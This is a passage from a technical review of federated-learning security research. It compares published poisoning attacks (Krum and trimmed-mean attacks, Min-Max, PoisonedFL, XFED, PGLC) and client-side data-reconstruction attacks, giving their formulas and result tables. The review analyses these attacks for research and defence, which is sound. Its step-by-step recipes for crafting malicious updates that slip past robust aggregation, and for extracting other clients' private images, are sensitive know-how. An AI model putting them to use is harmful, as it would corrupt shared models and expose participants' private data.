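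The theory still offers system designers little they can use for real neural networks. Chien and Li acknowledge that their bound improves on the standard one only after an initial period of training, and that the constants it needs are large for neural networks. Cebere and colleagues consider a bounded region unrealistic for such models. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) proves a bound that tightens as training proceeds, but only for strongly convex losses in generalised linear models, such as logistic regression.

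Audits can't replace a proof, because a failed attack doesn't show that a better one is impossible. Modi and colleagues say this about their own defence, which filters suspicious records out of DP-SGD training. In some tests it reduced the leakage that existing audits could detect to almost nothing, but the proven $\varepsilon$ stayed the same. They also note that whoever trains a model can often enforce the hidden-state setting by computing the gradients themselves and not publishing intermediate versions. In federated averaging, however, the clients compute the gradients and the server sends them intermediate versions of the model.

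## Poisoning experiments that vary what the attacker knows

An attacker who knew the other clients' updates could set the average to any value, but no ordinary client knows them. The cleanest way to measure how much that knowledge helps is to run the same attack with and without it and compare the damage. Only some published experiments do this. Many give the attacker one fixed set of facts and compare the results with those of attacks from other papers, which differ in method as well as in what the attacker knows.

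Most of the experiments use three small image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes and shoes) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). Each has ten classes, so an attack that raises the test error rate to about 90% has made the model no better than random guessing.

### One malicious client among ten

In their 2018 experiments, Bhagoji and colleagues had ten clients train a small network on Fashion-MNIST, with all ten taking part in every round. One malicious client was set up to make the global model classify one picture of a sandal as a sneaker and work normally on everything else. It held its own share of the training data and received the global model each round, but not the other clients' updates. It multiplied its own update by ten to cancel the averaging.

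The attack made the global model give the false label with 93% confidence by the third round and 99% by the fourth. The model still reached good accuracy on other images.

The attack was also easy to detect. Bhagoji and colleagues considered two checks. In the first, the server adds a single client's update to the global model and measures the accuracy of the result on held-out data. In the second, it compares the distances between the clients' updates. The malicious client's model was never within 10% of the global model's accuracy, so the accuracy check would have flagged it in every round. The malicious client could also be detected from the distances. Ordinary federated averaging includes neither check, and a server that uses secure aggregation can't run either one.

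The attacker can adapt to these checks. In a stealthier version of the attack, it also trained on its own correctly labelled data and added a penalty for straying from the other clients' average update in the previous round, which it calculated by subtracting one global model from the next. This version passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds. Bhagoji and colleagues then had the attacker alternate one boosted step toward the false label with ten steps of inconspicuous training. That version passed both checks in almost every round.

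The paper has one comparison that isolates the effect of knowing the other clients' last combined contribution. The attacker either ignored the other clients or used that contribution to forecast their next one. The table gives the global model's confidence in the false label.

| Round | Plain attack, no forecast | Plain attack, with forecast | Alternating attack, no forecast | Alternating attack, with forecast |
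|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 82% | 17% | 47% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% | 34% | 89% |
| 4 | 99% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

Without the forecast, the stealthy attacker needed about one more round to reach the same confidence. This delay is small for an attacker who takes part in every round, but it could matter to one who takes part in only a few.

The same client also succeeded against two robust aggregation rules. Krum chose its update in 26 of 40 rounds, although the attacker boosted it only by a factor of two. Under the coordinate-wise median, an unboosted update gave the false label close to 90% confidence in 11 of 14 rounds.

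When the malicious client added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to its data and trained normally, the global model did not learn the false label, because the client's update had too little weight without boosting.

### Full and partial knowledge

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, tested how much less effective an attack is when the attacker can't see the benign clients' data and local models. (Robust aggregation is usually called "Byzantine-robust", after the problem of reaching agreement when some participants lie.) By default, 20 of 100 clients were malicious and every client took part in every round. The clients' data differed moderately. In the ten-class datasets, half the images of each class went to one group of ten clients and the rest went to the other clients. An attacker with full knowledge could read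 every client's data and local model, while one with partial knowledge could read only those of its own 20 clients. Both received the global model and normally knew the aggregation rule.

For each parameter of the global model, the attacker works out whether it would rise or fall in this round without an attack, and records +1 for a rise or −1 for a fall in a vector $s$. The attacker then chooses its false models to move the global model as far as possible in the opposite direction.

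Against Krum, the attacker needs the server to select one of its models. It starts from the global model $w^t$ that it has just received and builds

$$w' = w^t - \lambda s$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the push. The other 19 malicious clients send almost identical models. Krum scores each model by its distances to its 78 nearest neighbours, and these 19 accomplices are almost at distance zero, so the false model only has to be reasonably close to 59 benign ones. The attacker starts with a large $\lambda$ and halves it until a simulated Krum selects the false model.

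The trimmed mean requires a different method. If a parameter would rise without the attack, the attacker gives all 20 of its clients values just below the lowest benign value. The server drops the 20 lowest values, which are the malicious ones, and the 20 highest, which are all benign. This lowers the average, because only the 60 lowest benign values remain. Fang and colleagues use the same method against the median.

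With partial knowledge, the attacker estimates the direction by averaging the honest local models of its own clients and comparing the average with $w^t$. It estimates the range of the benign values from the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of parameter $j$ across its own clients. If the benign values follow a normal distribution, the lowest of the 80 will probably lie above $\mu_j - 3\sigma_j$, so the attacker picks values between $\mu_j - 4\sigma_j$ and $\mu_j - 3\sigma_j$. Fang and colleagues put the chance that such a value falls outside the benign range at 90% or more. For Krum, the attacker runs its simulation with its own clients' honest models in place of the benign clients' models.

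The next table gives the final models' error rates, in per cent, in the order no attack / partial knowledge / full knowledge.

| Data and model | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 14 / 72 / 80 | 12 / 23 / 52 | 13 / 19 / 29 |
| MNIST, neural network | 11 / 75 / 77 | 6 / 14 / 23 | 6 / 28 / 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | 16 / 90 / 91 | 10 / 26 / 28 | 9 / 21 / 29 |
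| Colorectal tissue images, neural network | 29 / 73 / 81 | 17 / 69 / 69 | 17 / 57 / 63 |
| Breast cancer records, neural network | 3 / 17 / 17 | 2 / 14 / 15 | 3 / 17 / 18 |

The paper's headline result, an increase from 11% to 75% for Krum on MNIST, therefore comes from the partial-knowledge attack. Full knowledge added only two percentage points. Across all five rows, partial knowledge produced at least 85% of the increase that full knowledge produced under Krum. The other rules gave less consistent results. Under the trimmed mean, this share ranged from just over a quarter (MNIST with logistic regression) to 100% (tissue images).

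The direction estimates probably explain much of this difference. In early tests, Fang and colleagues found that an attack on Krum produced high error rates even if it ignored the direction in which each parameter was moving, but attacks on the trimmed mean and the median were much weaker when they ignored it. On MNIST with the neural network and the trimmed mean, the partial-knowledge attacker guessed 76% of the directions correctly. The other 24% of its pushes helped the benign clients, so its net push was about half what it would have been with every direction correct. It also raised the error rate about half as much as the full-knowledge attacker did (8 points instead of 17), although error rates need not be proportional to the net push.

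The attacker's knowledge mattered more when the server kept the best global model from training instead of the last one. With median aggregation and the neural network on MNIST, keeping the best model cut the error under the partial-knowledge attack from 28% to 11%, but left it at 32% under the full-knowledge attack. The test slightly favored the server because it used the test data to pick the best model.

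Not knowing the aggregation rule could weaken an attack more than not knowing the benign models. In a test on MNIST with logistic regression, an attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error from 14% to 70%, while an attack designed for the trimmed mean left it at 14%. The Krum attack raised the trimmed mean's error from 12% to only 15%, compared with 25% for the trimmed-mean attack.

Knowledge is also of little use to an attacker who can't turn it into a harmful update. Fang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the mean and spread of all 100 local models but drew its false values at random from that distribution. This attack barely affected most of the models. They gave another attacker every client's training data but let it poison only the data on its own clients. After ten days of computation, it had produced 240 poisoned examples. These raised the error from 10% to 15% under a plain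 average, and by at most two percentage points under the robust rules. A partial-knowledge attacker who could falsify its local models raised the error under the plain average to 54%.

### Estimating the benign updates from a few devices

Fang and colleagues' attacker places its false values outside the benign range. *A Little Is Enough*, published by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg in 2019, describes an attacker who stays well inside it. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, give its formula for parameter $j$ as

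$$\Delta_j = \mu_j \pm z\,\sigma_j$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign updates and $z$ lies between 0 and 1. All malicious clients send the same values.

Suppose four compromised clients first train honestly and get 0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.15 for one parameter. The mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Fang and colleagues' attacker would send a value between −0.10 and −0.05 to pull the parameter down. With $z = 0.3$, the attacker in *A Little Is Enough* would send 0.085, which lies between the honest values of 0.05 and 0.15.

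Such a small shift can work, for example, when 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server uses the median. If the malicious clients all send the same value and 31 of the 80 benign values lie below it, that value becomes the median, because the 31 and the 20 together are a majority. In a normal distribution, 39% of values (31 of 80) lie more than 0.29 standard deviations below the mean. The attacker can therefore shift the median by 0.29 standard deviations in every parameter and every round, while many honest clients send more extreme values.

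The formula works with any sample of benign updates, but the quality of the estimate depends on the sample. With 20 compromised clients, the error in the estimated mean is typically about a fifth of a standard deviation if all clients have similar data. A single client has only one update from each round, so it can't estimate the spread. Taking over more clients therefore gives an attacker better information as well as more influence over the average, and an experiment that varies the number of malicious clients changes both. Mouri and colleagues are inconsistent about what this attacker sees, giving it all the benign updates in their appendix but only those of the compromised clients in their results.

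*Manipulating the Byzantine*, by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), separates whether the attacker knows the benign clients' updates from whether it knows the aggregation rule, which gives four combinations.

| | Knows the aggregation rule | Doesn't know the aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the benign updates | The strongest attacker, useful as an upper bound | Can imitate benign updates but not test against the rule |
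| Knows only its own clients' updates | Can test its attack on a simulated server, using its own clients as a sample | The weakest attacker, and the closest to an ordinary client |

All four levels assume that the attacker receives the global model. The scheme has no level for an attacker who doesn't.

For attackers who don't know the server's aggregation rule, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed Min-Max. The attacker takes the average of the benign updates it knows and shifts it as far as possible in a harmful direction, while keeping its distance from every benign update within the largest distance between any two benign updates. A related attack, Min-Sum, instead limits the sum of the squared distances from the malicious update to the benign ones.

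This condition keeps the attacker inside the benign range when there is only one parameter, but leaves much more room when there are many. If benign updates vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters, two of them are typically $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart, but each is only $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from their average. By Pythagoras, an attacker can move $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the average, perpendicular to the benign deviations, before it is further from the benign updates than they are from each other. A rule that uses only distances between updates would not detect this shift, which amounts to one standard deviation in every parameter, over three times the shift in the median example.

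### Attackers who have only the broadcasts

More recent attacks need even less information. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) propose PoisonedFL for an attacker who has no genuine training data, sees no genuine local models and doesn't know the server's defence. According to Mouri and colleagues, the attacker registers fake clients and uses only the sequence of global models that the server sends them.

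Xie and colleagues argue that earlier attacks lose much of their effect because their malicious updates in different rounds partly cancel out. Suppose an attacker shifts a parameter by 0.01 in each of 400 rounds. The total shift will typically be about 0.2 if the direction is random each time, but 4 if the direction never changes. PoisonedFL therefore keeps its false updates pointing the same way throughout training, which an attacker can do without knowing anything about the other clients.

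Mouri and colleagues study compromised clients that can't communicate with each other during training. In their scenario, malware infects many phones and acts on each one separately. Each infected client knows its own data, its own honest local model and the global models it has received, but not the aggregation rule or the server's defence. The clients still cooperate in one sense, since they all run the same program with the same aim.

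The attack, XFED, starts from the client's honest local model $w_n$ and adds a push of size $\gamma$ in a fixed type of direction:

$$w' = w_n - \gamma\,\frac{w_n}{\lVert w_n\rVert_2}$$

The push should be as large as possible without making the result an outlier. Earlier attackers judged this from the differences between several clients' updates, but an isolated client has only one. XFED uses the changes in the global model instead. For each parameter, the client lists the changes between successive global models, takes their median, and then takes the median distance of the changes from that median (the median absolute deviation, or MAD). The size of the push is

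$$\gamma = \lVert \mathrm{median} + 4\cdot\mathrm{MAD}\rVert_2$$

In the one-parameter example from the last section, the global model went from 2.00 to 2.12, 2.20 and 2.24, so it changed by 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04. The median change is 0.08 and the MAD is 0.04, so $\gamma = 0.08 + 4 \times 0.04 = 0.24$. A client whose honest local model is 2.27 would send $2.27 - 0.24 = 2.03$.

Mouri and colleagues reason that all benign clients start from the same model, so large or widely spread updates tend to produce a large change in the global model, though they don't claim that the two are equal. When clients have different data, their updates partly cancel in the average, and the change in the global model understates how far apart the updates are. The factor of 4 partly compensates for this. The formula also keeps the sign of the median, so if the parameter had fallen by 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04 instead,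 $\gamma$ would be only 0.08.

Mouri and colleagues describe the direction of the push as the reverse of the client's benign update. However, they define $w_n$ as the whole local model, so the formula pulls all the parameters toward zero. Since a model's parameters change slowly, this direction would stay almost the same from round to round. That would give XFED the consistency that Xie and colleagues recommend, which may explain some of its success.

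The following table shows results on MNIST with 100 clients, 20% of them malicious. The last three columns give the drop in accuracy in percentage points. For PoisonedFL, the malicious clients are fake, and for Min-Max, they pool their honest updates.

| Defence | What the server does | Accuracy without attack | XFED | Min-Max | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Averages all updates | 95.0% | 81.4 | 17.7 | 83.6 |
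| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | 94.6% | 12.2 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops extreme values of each parameter | 94.7% | 15.2 | 13.6 | 14.0 |
| Multi-Krum | Averages the updates closest to their neighbours | 94.6% | 12.5 | 9.1 | 4.7 |
| Clipped clustering | Limits sizes, then averages the larger of two clusters | 94.1% | 80.1 | 23.6 | 5.6 |
| SignGuard | Filters by the shares of positive and negative values | 95.3% | 81.2 | 25.2 | 6.9 |
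| FreqFed | Filters by frequency patterns in the updates | 94.3% | 80.9 | 35.2 | 6.8 |
| FLAME | Removes updates that lie unusually far away | 93.3% | 79.2 | 34.1 | 3.6 |
| FoolsGold | Gives less weight to updates that resemble each other | 94.8% | 36.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| FLTrust | Compares updates with one from the server's own trusted data | 95.5% | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.2 |

Clipped clustering, SignGuard, FreqFed and FLAME did almost nothing against XFED. Mouri and colleagues explain that these defences remove whole updates that look like outliers, so an update that doesn't look like one gets through intact. The median and the trimmed mean work on each parameter separately, so they can still discard some of that update's values. FLTrust resisted the attack best, but it needs a small set of trusted data on the server. XFED could break several of the filters even when only 5% of the clients were malicious.

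Other attacks were stronger than XFED in some rows. Under the trimmed mean, for example, Fang and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy by 21.3 points, but that attacker knew which rule the server used. Mouri and colleagues also tested a version of XFED that pushes every parameter equally. It lowered accuracy by only 29.4 points against the undefended average, compared with 81.4 for the main version. Changing the direction of an attack can therefore matter more than most of the differences in attacker knowledge in these experiments.

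Mouri and colleagues' experiments show that an attacker can do great damage without seeing any other client's update. The table doesn't show that such an isolated attacker is better off than an informed one, because Min-Max and XFED use different directions and limits, and Mouri and colleagues didn't test whether extra knowledge improves XFED. In most of these tests, every client's data came from the same distribution, which helps an isolated attacker because its own honest model then resembles the other clients' models. In tests where the clients' data differed, XFED's impact on MNIST stayed about the same.

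The mix of clients in a round also affects these results. Against Multi-Krum, PoisonedFL lowered accuracy on a dataset of customer purchases by 4.7 points when all 100 clients took part in every round, and by 41.4 points when the server drew 100 of 10,000 clients each time. Mouri and colleagues note that the number of malicious clients then varies from round to round. It will exceed 20 by chance in about 44% of rounds.

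Mouri and colleagues assume that the server sends the global model to all clients in every round. If only the selected clients received it, as in ordinary federated averaging, a client in that larger test would get it about five times in 500 rounds. Each change it saw would span about 100 rounds, so its estimate of $\gamma$ would probably be much too large. A short history is enough for XFED, however, which did about as much damage with the last four changes as with the last 36.

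### Knowledge under local differential privacy

Under local differential privacy, each client adds the noise before it sends anything, so unlike in the user-level design, it doesn't have to trust the server. The usual definition protects only single records. The noise makes it harder for the server to judge whether an update is honest.

*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tests three levels of attacker knowledge in this setting. An attacker with local knowledge has only its own data and the global model. One with partial knowledge also knows how many clients are benign and how many malicious. One with global knowledge also intercepts the noisy updates that benign clients send to the server. An encrypted connection would prevent that interception, so the last level is best read as an upper bound.

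The local-knowledge attacker reverses its training. It starts from the global model and takes steps that increase the loss on its own data. The partial-knowledge attacker computes two models, both starting from the global one. It trains honestly to get an estimate $w_{\mathrm{est}}$ of what a benign client will send, and in reverse to get a target $w_{\mathrm{target}}$. With $N$ clients, $n$ of them malicious, each malicious client then sends

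$$w' = \frac{N\,w_{\mathrm{target}} - (N-n)\,w_{\mathrm{est}}}{n}$$

With 2 malicious clients out of 20, each sends $10\,w_{\mathrm{target}} - 9\,w_{\mathrm{est}}$. If the estimate $w_{\mathrm{est}}$ is right, the average equals $w_{\mathrm{target}}$. This is the same boosting and correction as before, shared among several attackers.

Knowing the two numbers often made attacks against a plain average much more effective. On Fashion-MNIST, with a method in which clients add noise to their gradients (LDPSGD), the error was 22.4% without an attack. The two malicious clients raised it to 55.9% with local knowledge and to 90.0% with partial knowledge. On MNIST, the error reached 84.7% with local knowledge, and partial knowledge added only four points. The malicious clients in these runs added the required noise, as the other clients did.

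Knowing the number of clients helped the attacker only as long as the server accepted large updates. In a test on Fashion-MNIST, 3 of 20 clients were malicious and the server used Multi-Krum, a robust aggregation rule. The local-knowledge attack raised the error from 22.4% to 30.6%. The partial-knowledge attack had no effect, probably because its scaled-up updates stood out and the server discarded them.

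Global knowledge restored the attacker's advantage. Wang and colleagues' adaptive attack uses the intercepted updates to find the region that the rule will accept, and moves the false model back into that region after each training step. With 15% of clients malicious, it pushed the error under Multi-Krum above 60%. Under the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, the error exceeded 50%. For LDPSGD under the trimmed mean, the best attack with partial knowledge reached an error of 38.7%, and the best with local knowledge reached 32.1%. But with another method, PrivateFL, a local-knowledge attacker who skipped the noise step reached 55.5%. Skipping the noise, which the attacker can do on its own device, here made up for not seeing the benign updates.

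The privacy in these experiments was weak. LDPSGD and PrivateFL had $\varepsilon = 13$ on the two simpler image sets and $\varepsilon = 85$ on CIFAR-10. At $\varepsilon = 13$, the multiplier $e^\varepsilon$ in the differential privacy bound is over 400,000. With stronger privacy, the benign updates would be noisier and the results could differ.

### Attacks without the global model

Almost all the attackers described so far receive the global model, including those described as having minimal knowledge. Bhagoji and colleagues' attacker starts its training from that model and predicts the other clients' contribution by subtraction. Fang and colleagues' attacker needs it to build the false model it uses against Krum and to guess whether each parameter is increasing or decreasing. An attacker who estimates the mean and spread of benign updates needs compromised clients that have trained honestly,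 which they can't do in the open without the global model. XFED gets the size of its perturbation from successive global models and the direction from a local model trained from the latest one. PoisonedFL's attacker learns about the training only from the global models the server broadcasts.

Some of these steps fail without the global model, and others become guesses. Tests by Mouri and colleagues suggest how much a bad guess about the size of the push could weaken the attack. They replaced the factor of 4 in XFED's formula with 0 or 100. Against SignGuard, the attack then lowered accuracy by 23.5 and 4.5 points, respectively, instead of 81.2. Even against the undefended average, it lowered accuracy by only 24.6 and 10 points instead of 81.4. The paper doesn't explain why a very large push does so little when the server rejects nothing.

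An attacker might instead train a stand-in model on its own data and compute the attack from it. This would be a poor substitute here, because two networks trained separately can do the same job with very different parameters, so a mean or direction computed from one may not match the other's. None of these experiments includes such an attack.

None of them runs the same attack with and without the global model either. The closest evidence comes from attacks that don't need the global model. In label flipping, a malicious client changes the labels in its training data and then trains as the protocol requires. The client could still do this if the training ran inside a TEE that hides the model, because the client supplies the data. Fang and colleagues found that label flipping often had little effect. With 20 of 100 clients flipping labels, the neural network's error on MNIST stayed at about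 10% under Krum and 7% under the trimmed mean, but rose from 6% to 16% under the median. On the tissue images, the error rose from 29% to 43% under Krum and from 17% to 37% under the trimmed mean. The partial-knowledge attack on the model raised the error on the same images to 73% under Krum and 69% under the trimmed mean.

Newer data-poisoning attacks may do better. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PCDM*, assume an attacker that can alter only the data on its own clients and can't interfere with training. The attacker uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make training images that look legitimate but harm the global model. Sun and colleagues report more damage and fewer detectable anomalies than earlier methods produced. They call this a black-box attack, although the server in their system sends the global model to every client. They restrict what the attacker can change,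 so their results don't show what it could do if it couldn't see the model.

Wang and colleagues include a random attack that appears to need no model. In a third method, LDP-FL, each client sends one of two permitted values for every parameter, and the malicious clients chose between them at random. Two such clients out of 20 raised the error on MNIST from 11.3% to 56.3%. This result is hard to explain, though Wang and colleagues suggest that the method is very sensitive to disturbances. At the privacy level they used, $\varepsilon = 0.75$, an honest client picks the higher value with a probability between 32% and 68%, so its choices are already close to random. Two clients choosing completely at random should weaken the signal by only about a tenth. The paper describes the random updates as vectors of zeros and ones. If the clients sent those numbers instead of the two permitted values,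 the damage may have come from the size of the numbers, and the server could easily have rejected them.

The final table collects the comparisons. "Broadcasts" means the attacker receives the global model. All error rates are for the final global model.

| Experiment | Malicious clients | What the attacker knew | Effect of removing or changing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagoji and colleagues, alternating attack on Fashion-MNIST | 1 of 10 | Broadcasts, own data | Without a forecast of the others' updates, confidence in the false label at round 3 fell from 89% to 34%; by round 4 it was 88% instead of 100% |
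| Fang and colleagues, Krum, MNIST neural network | 20 of 100 | Broadcasts, rule, all local models or only its own | Error fell from 77% to 75% without the benign models (11% with no attack) |
| Fang and colleagues, trimmed mean, same network | 20 of 100 | Same | Error fell from 23% to 14% (6% with no attack) |
| Fang and colleagues, Krum, MNIST logistic regression | 20 of 100 | Broadcasts, own clients' models, right or wrong rule | Error fell from 70% to 14% when the attacker assumed the trimmed mean (14% with no attack) |
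| Fang and colleagues, label flipping, tissue images, Krum | 20 of 100 | Own data; no use of the broadcasts | Error of 43%, against 73% for the partial-knowledge model attack (29% with no attack) |
| Mouri and colleagues, XFED, SignGuard, MNIST | 20 of 100 | Broadcasts, own client only | Fall in accuracy shrank from 81.2 points to 23.5 or 4.5 with a badly chosen push |
| Mouri and colleagues' test of PoisonedFL, trimmed mean, MNIST | 20% fake clients | Broadcasts only | Accuracy fell by 14.0 points; no test with more or less knowledge |
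| Wang and colleagues, plain average, LDPSGD, Fashion-MNIST | 2 of 20 | Broadcasts, own data, with or without client numbers | Error fell from 90.0% to 55.9% without the numbers (22.4% with no attack) |
| Wang and colleagues, trimmed mean, LDPSGD, Fashion-MNIST | 3 of 20 | Broadcasts, own data; then client numbers; then benign updates | Error above 50% with global knowledge, 38.7% with partial and 32.1% with local (22.2% with no attack) |
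| Wang and colleagues, random values, LDP-FL, MNIST | 2 of 20 | No use of the broadcasts | Error of 56.3% (11.3% with no attack), with doubts about the cause |

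## Experiments on inferring other clients' data from a client's position

XFED and PoisonedFL can damage the global model without access to the other clients' updates. Learning about other clients' data is harder for a client, because it needs some trace of that data and can look for it only in the global model. The server is better placed because it receives every client's update separately, unless the system uses secure aggregation.

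The difference is easiest to see in gradient inversion, the standard way to reconstruct training data. The attacker has a gradient $g$ that someone else computed on private images. The attacker starts with dummy images of random noise, computes the gradient $\check g$ they produce on the same model, and adjusts them to minimise $\lVert \check g - g\rVert^2$. If the two gradients match, the dummy images may resemble the private ones.

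Suppose ten clients each take one training step on 100 images. The server can invert each client's gradient separately, so each inversion involves only 100 images. A client that subtracts one global model from the next gets an update averaged over 1,000 images, or 900 after it removes its own contribution. If clients take several local steps, the averaged update is even harder to invert because it combines gradients computed at different model weights.

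A client can try to infer other clients' data by watching how the global model changes, or by sending false updates that make their data leave a stronger trace in the next average. Yue, Jin and colleagues note in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) that secure aggregation prevents neither, because the client still receives the global model.

### The early attacks

In *Deep Models under the GAN* (2017), Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz used a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another, the discriminator, evaluates them. The attacking client used the global model as the discriminator and trained its generator to produce images resembling those of other clients. Yue and colleagues describe the output of such methods as representative inputs, so a realistic image may not match any actual record.

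Two papers from 2019 describe attacks that infer facts about other clients' data without reconstructing it. Melis and colleagues inferred properties of the training data. Their attacker runs data with and without a property through the global model and checks which of the resulting gradients look more like the observed ones. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr studied membership inference, including an active attack called gradient ascent, in which the attacker raises the model's loss on a record that it suspects another client holds. If a client does hold the record, its training lowers the loss again, and the attacker can observe the drop.

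Gradient ascent still works in recent tests. In *Find a Scapegoat*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2025) ran it with ten malicious clients out of 50. In the best round, the attack correctly classified 77% of the test records as members or non-members.

### Keeping the model poorly trained

Yue and colleagues study a "maliciously curious" client, which sends false updates to reconstruct other clients' images. It acts alone and knows the global model, the number of clients and the batch size (how many images each client uses per training step).

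The attacker takes part in two consecutive rounds and estimates the average gradient as $(w^t - w^{t+1})/\eta$. It then simulates the whole federation, with dummy images for every client, and adjusts the images until the simulated average matches the observed one. It doesn't know the aggregation rule, so it tries several, including a plain average, a smoothed median and a substitute for Krum that picks one simulated client at random. It keeps the rule that fits best.

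The attacker has far more unknowns than equations. Ten clients with batches of 100 images, each with 784 pixels, give 784,000 unknown values, while the small network in these experiments has only tens of thousands of parameters. Yue and colleagues therefore use an autoencoder, a network trained beforehand to turn short codes into plausible images, and search over the codes instead of the pixels. This makes the search feasible but makes it harder to tell how much of a reconstructed image comes from the private data.

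The false updates are meant to slow training down, because gradients reveal more while the model still makes large errors. Yue and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reconstruction error for clients that take one local step per round. Without its constants, the bound in round $t$ is

$$\sqrt{t\,\big[L(w^0)-L(w^{t+1})\big]} + t\sigma + e_0$$

The bracketed term is how much the loss has fallen since training began, $\sigma$ is the level of any privacy noise that clients add, and $e_0$ is the error of a reconstruction from the first gradient. If the model has hardly improved, its gradients are still close to the first one, so the attacker can invert them about as well. Keeping the loss high therefore keeps the bound low. But an upper bound can rise without the error rising, so the theory needs support from experiments.

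The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with ten clients that held different mixtures of classes. Yue and colleagues compared a client that only observed with one that reversed the sign of its gradient, one that sent random numbers and one that planted a backdoor. All three kinds of false update lowered the reconstruction error, and sign reversal tended to lower it most. But sign reversal reduced the model's final accuracy on MNIST from 81.4% to 48.1%, a drop that a server would very likely notice.

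The backdoor had a smaller effect on reconstruction. The table gives the root-mean-square error per pixel after ten rounds for three standard ways of randomly initializing a network's weights.

| Starting weights | MNIST, listening only | MNIST, with backdoor | Fashion-MNIST, listening only | Fashion-MNIST, with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiming | 0.291 | 0.278 | 0.392 | 0.388 |
| LeCun | 0.285 | 0.265 | 0.352 | 0.335 |
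| Orthogonal | 0.277 | 0.247 | 0.336 | 0.323 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the starting weights made more difference than the backdoor. The errors are large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a uniform grey image of average brightness would have an error of about 0.31 on MNIST and 0.35 on Fashion-MNIST, which is lower than the error of some of these reconstructions. The published examples show recognisable digits and clothes, and the method had a lower error than an older one in the first round (0.29 against 0.41 on MNIST). But Yue and colleagues report no success rate, such as the share of private images that someone could recognise from their reconstructions.

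Yue and colleagues tested local differential privacy at noise levels that gave $\varepsilon$ values of 3.3, 1.7 and 1.2. In the first 20 rounds, more noise went with a lower reconstruction error, which they attribute to slower training. Later on, the strongest noise did hinder the attacker, but it also cut the model's accuracy from 58.9% to 16.5% on Fashion-MNIST with the backdoor attacker.

The early result need not contradict the guarantee. At $\varepsilon = 1.2$ and a negligible $\delta$, an observer can multiply its odds that a particular record was in the data by at most 3.3, however good its reconstructions look. If images improve under that much noise, the improvement probably comes more from the autoencoder's model of typical images than from any one private record.

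A passive client reconstructed other clients' data with lower error under Krum, the median and two other robust aggregation rules than under a plain average. Yue and colleagues expected this, since these rules can leave out some clients' updates and slow training. Even with no poisoning, Krum reduced the accuracy on MNIST from 82.0% to 59.2%. Under Krum, the attacker also has only one client's update to invert.

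Against active attackers, the results depended on the combination of rule and attack. The median protected better than the plain average against sign reversal on Fashion-MNIST. Divide and Conquer, which removes updates that stand out along their main direction of variation, restored some accuracy under the same attack but could make reconstruction easier. Even with privacy noise added, Krum left the error below the undefended level for both the backdoor and sign reversal.

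### Making one class stand out

*Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called Poisoning Gradient Leakage from Client (PGLC), which poisons the model late in training so that it fails on one class of images. The model is already good at the other classes, so their images produce small gradients. When a client next trains on an image of the targeted class, that image produces a large gradient.

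This can work because the gradient from one targeted image can outweigh the summed gradients from many ordinary images. In a standard classifier, the error signal for the correct class has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives that class. Suppose $p$ is 0.99 for 1,023 ordinary images and close to zero for one targeted image. The signals are then 0.01 for each ordinary image and about 1 for the targeted one. If the ordinary gradients point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about $0.01\times\sqrt{1023}\approx 0.32$, which is smaller than the targeted image's signal. If they all pointed the same way, their sum would have a length of about 10, which is much larger than that signal.

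The attacker starts by making a malicious model on its own machine. If it has images of the targeted class, it alternates between steps that increase the loss on those images and ordinary training steps on other classes. If it has none, it first extracts rough images from the global model by searching for inputs that the model assigns to that class.

The attacker must then move the global model toward the malicious one without being filtered out by the server. Each malicious client sends

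$$\Delta_m = \gamma u + \beta\,\Delta_{\mathrm{honest}}$$

where $u$ is the direction from the global model to the malicious model and $\Delta_{\mathrm{honest}}$ is the average of the malicious clients' honest updates. The attacker chooses $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to bring the result close to the previous round's aggregate, which it obtains by subtraction. It can repeat this over several rounds. From then on, it inverts every change in the global model, because it can't tell in advance which rounds will include an image of the targeted class.

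Wei and colleagues tested PGLC with 10 to 50 clients, about a fifth of them malicious. The table shows structural similarity scores for ten clients without robust aggregation. A score of 1 means two images are identical, and a score near 0 means they have almost nothing in common.

| Images | Batch size | Best earlier method | PGLC, data on all classes | PGLC, data on the targeted class and some others | PGLC, no data on the targeted class |
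|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 0.006 | 0.470 | 0.216 | 0.299 |
| TinyImageNet | 32 | 0.007 | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.301 |
| CalTech256 | 8 | 0.004 | 0.386 or less | 0.386 | 0.320 |

The exact CalTech256 score was 0.362 with data on all classes, slightly lower than with data on only some of them. Having data on more classes therefore didn't always improve the result.

Four robust aggregation rules failed to stop the attack. On a different measure of image quality, the attacker did about as well against Multi-Krum and a related rule, Bulyan, as against no defence. A rule that weights clients' updates protected the image somewhat better because it diluted the targeted image's share. Wei and colleagues write that structural similarity stayed above 0.2 in all these tests, but their results include scores as low as 0.121.

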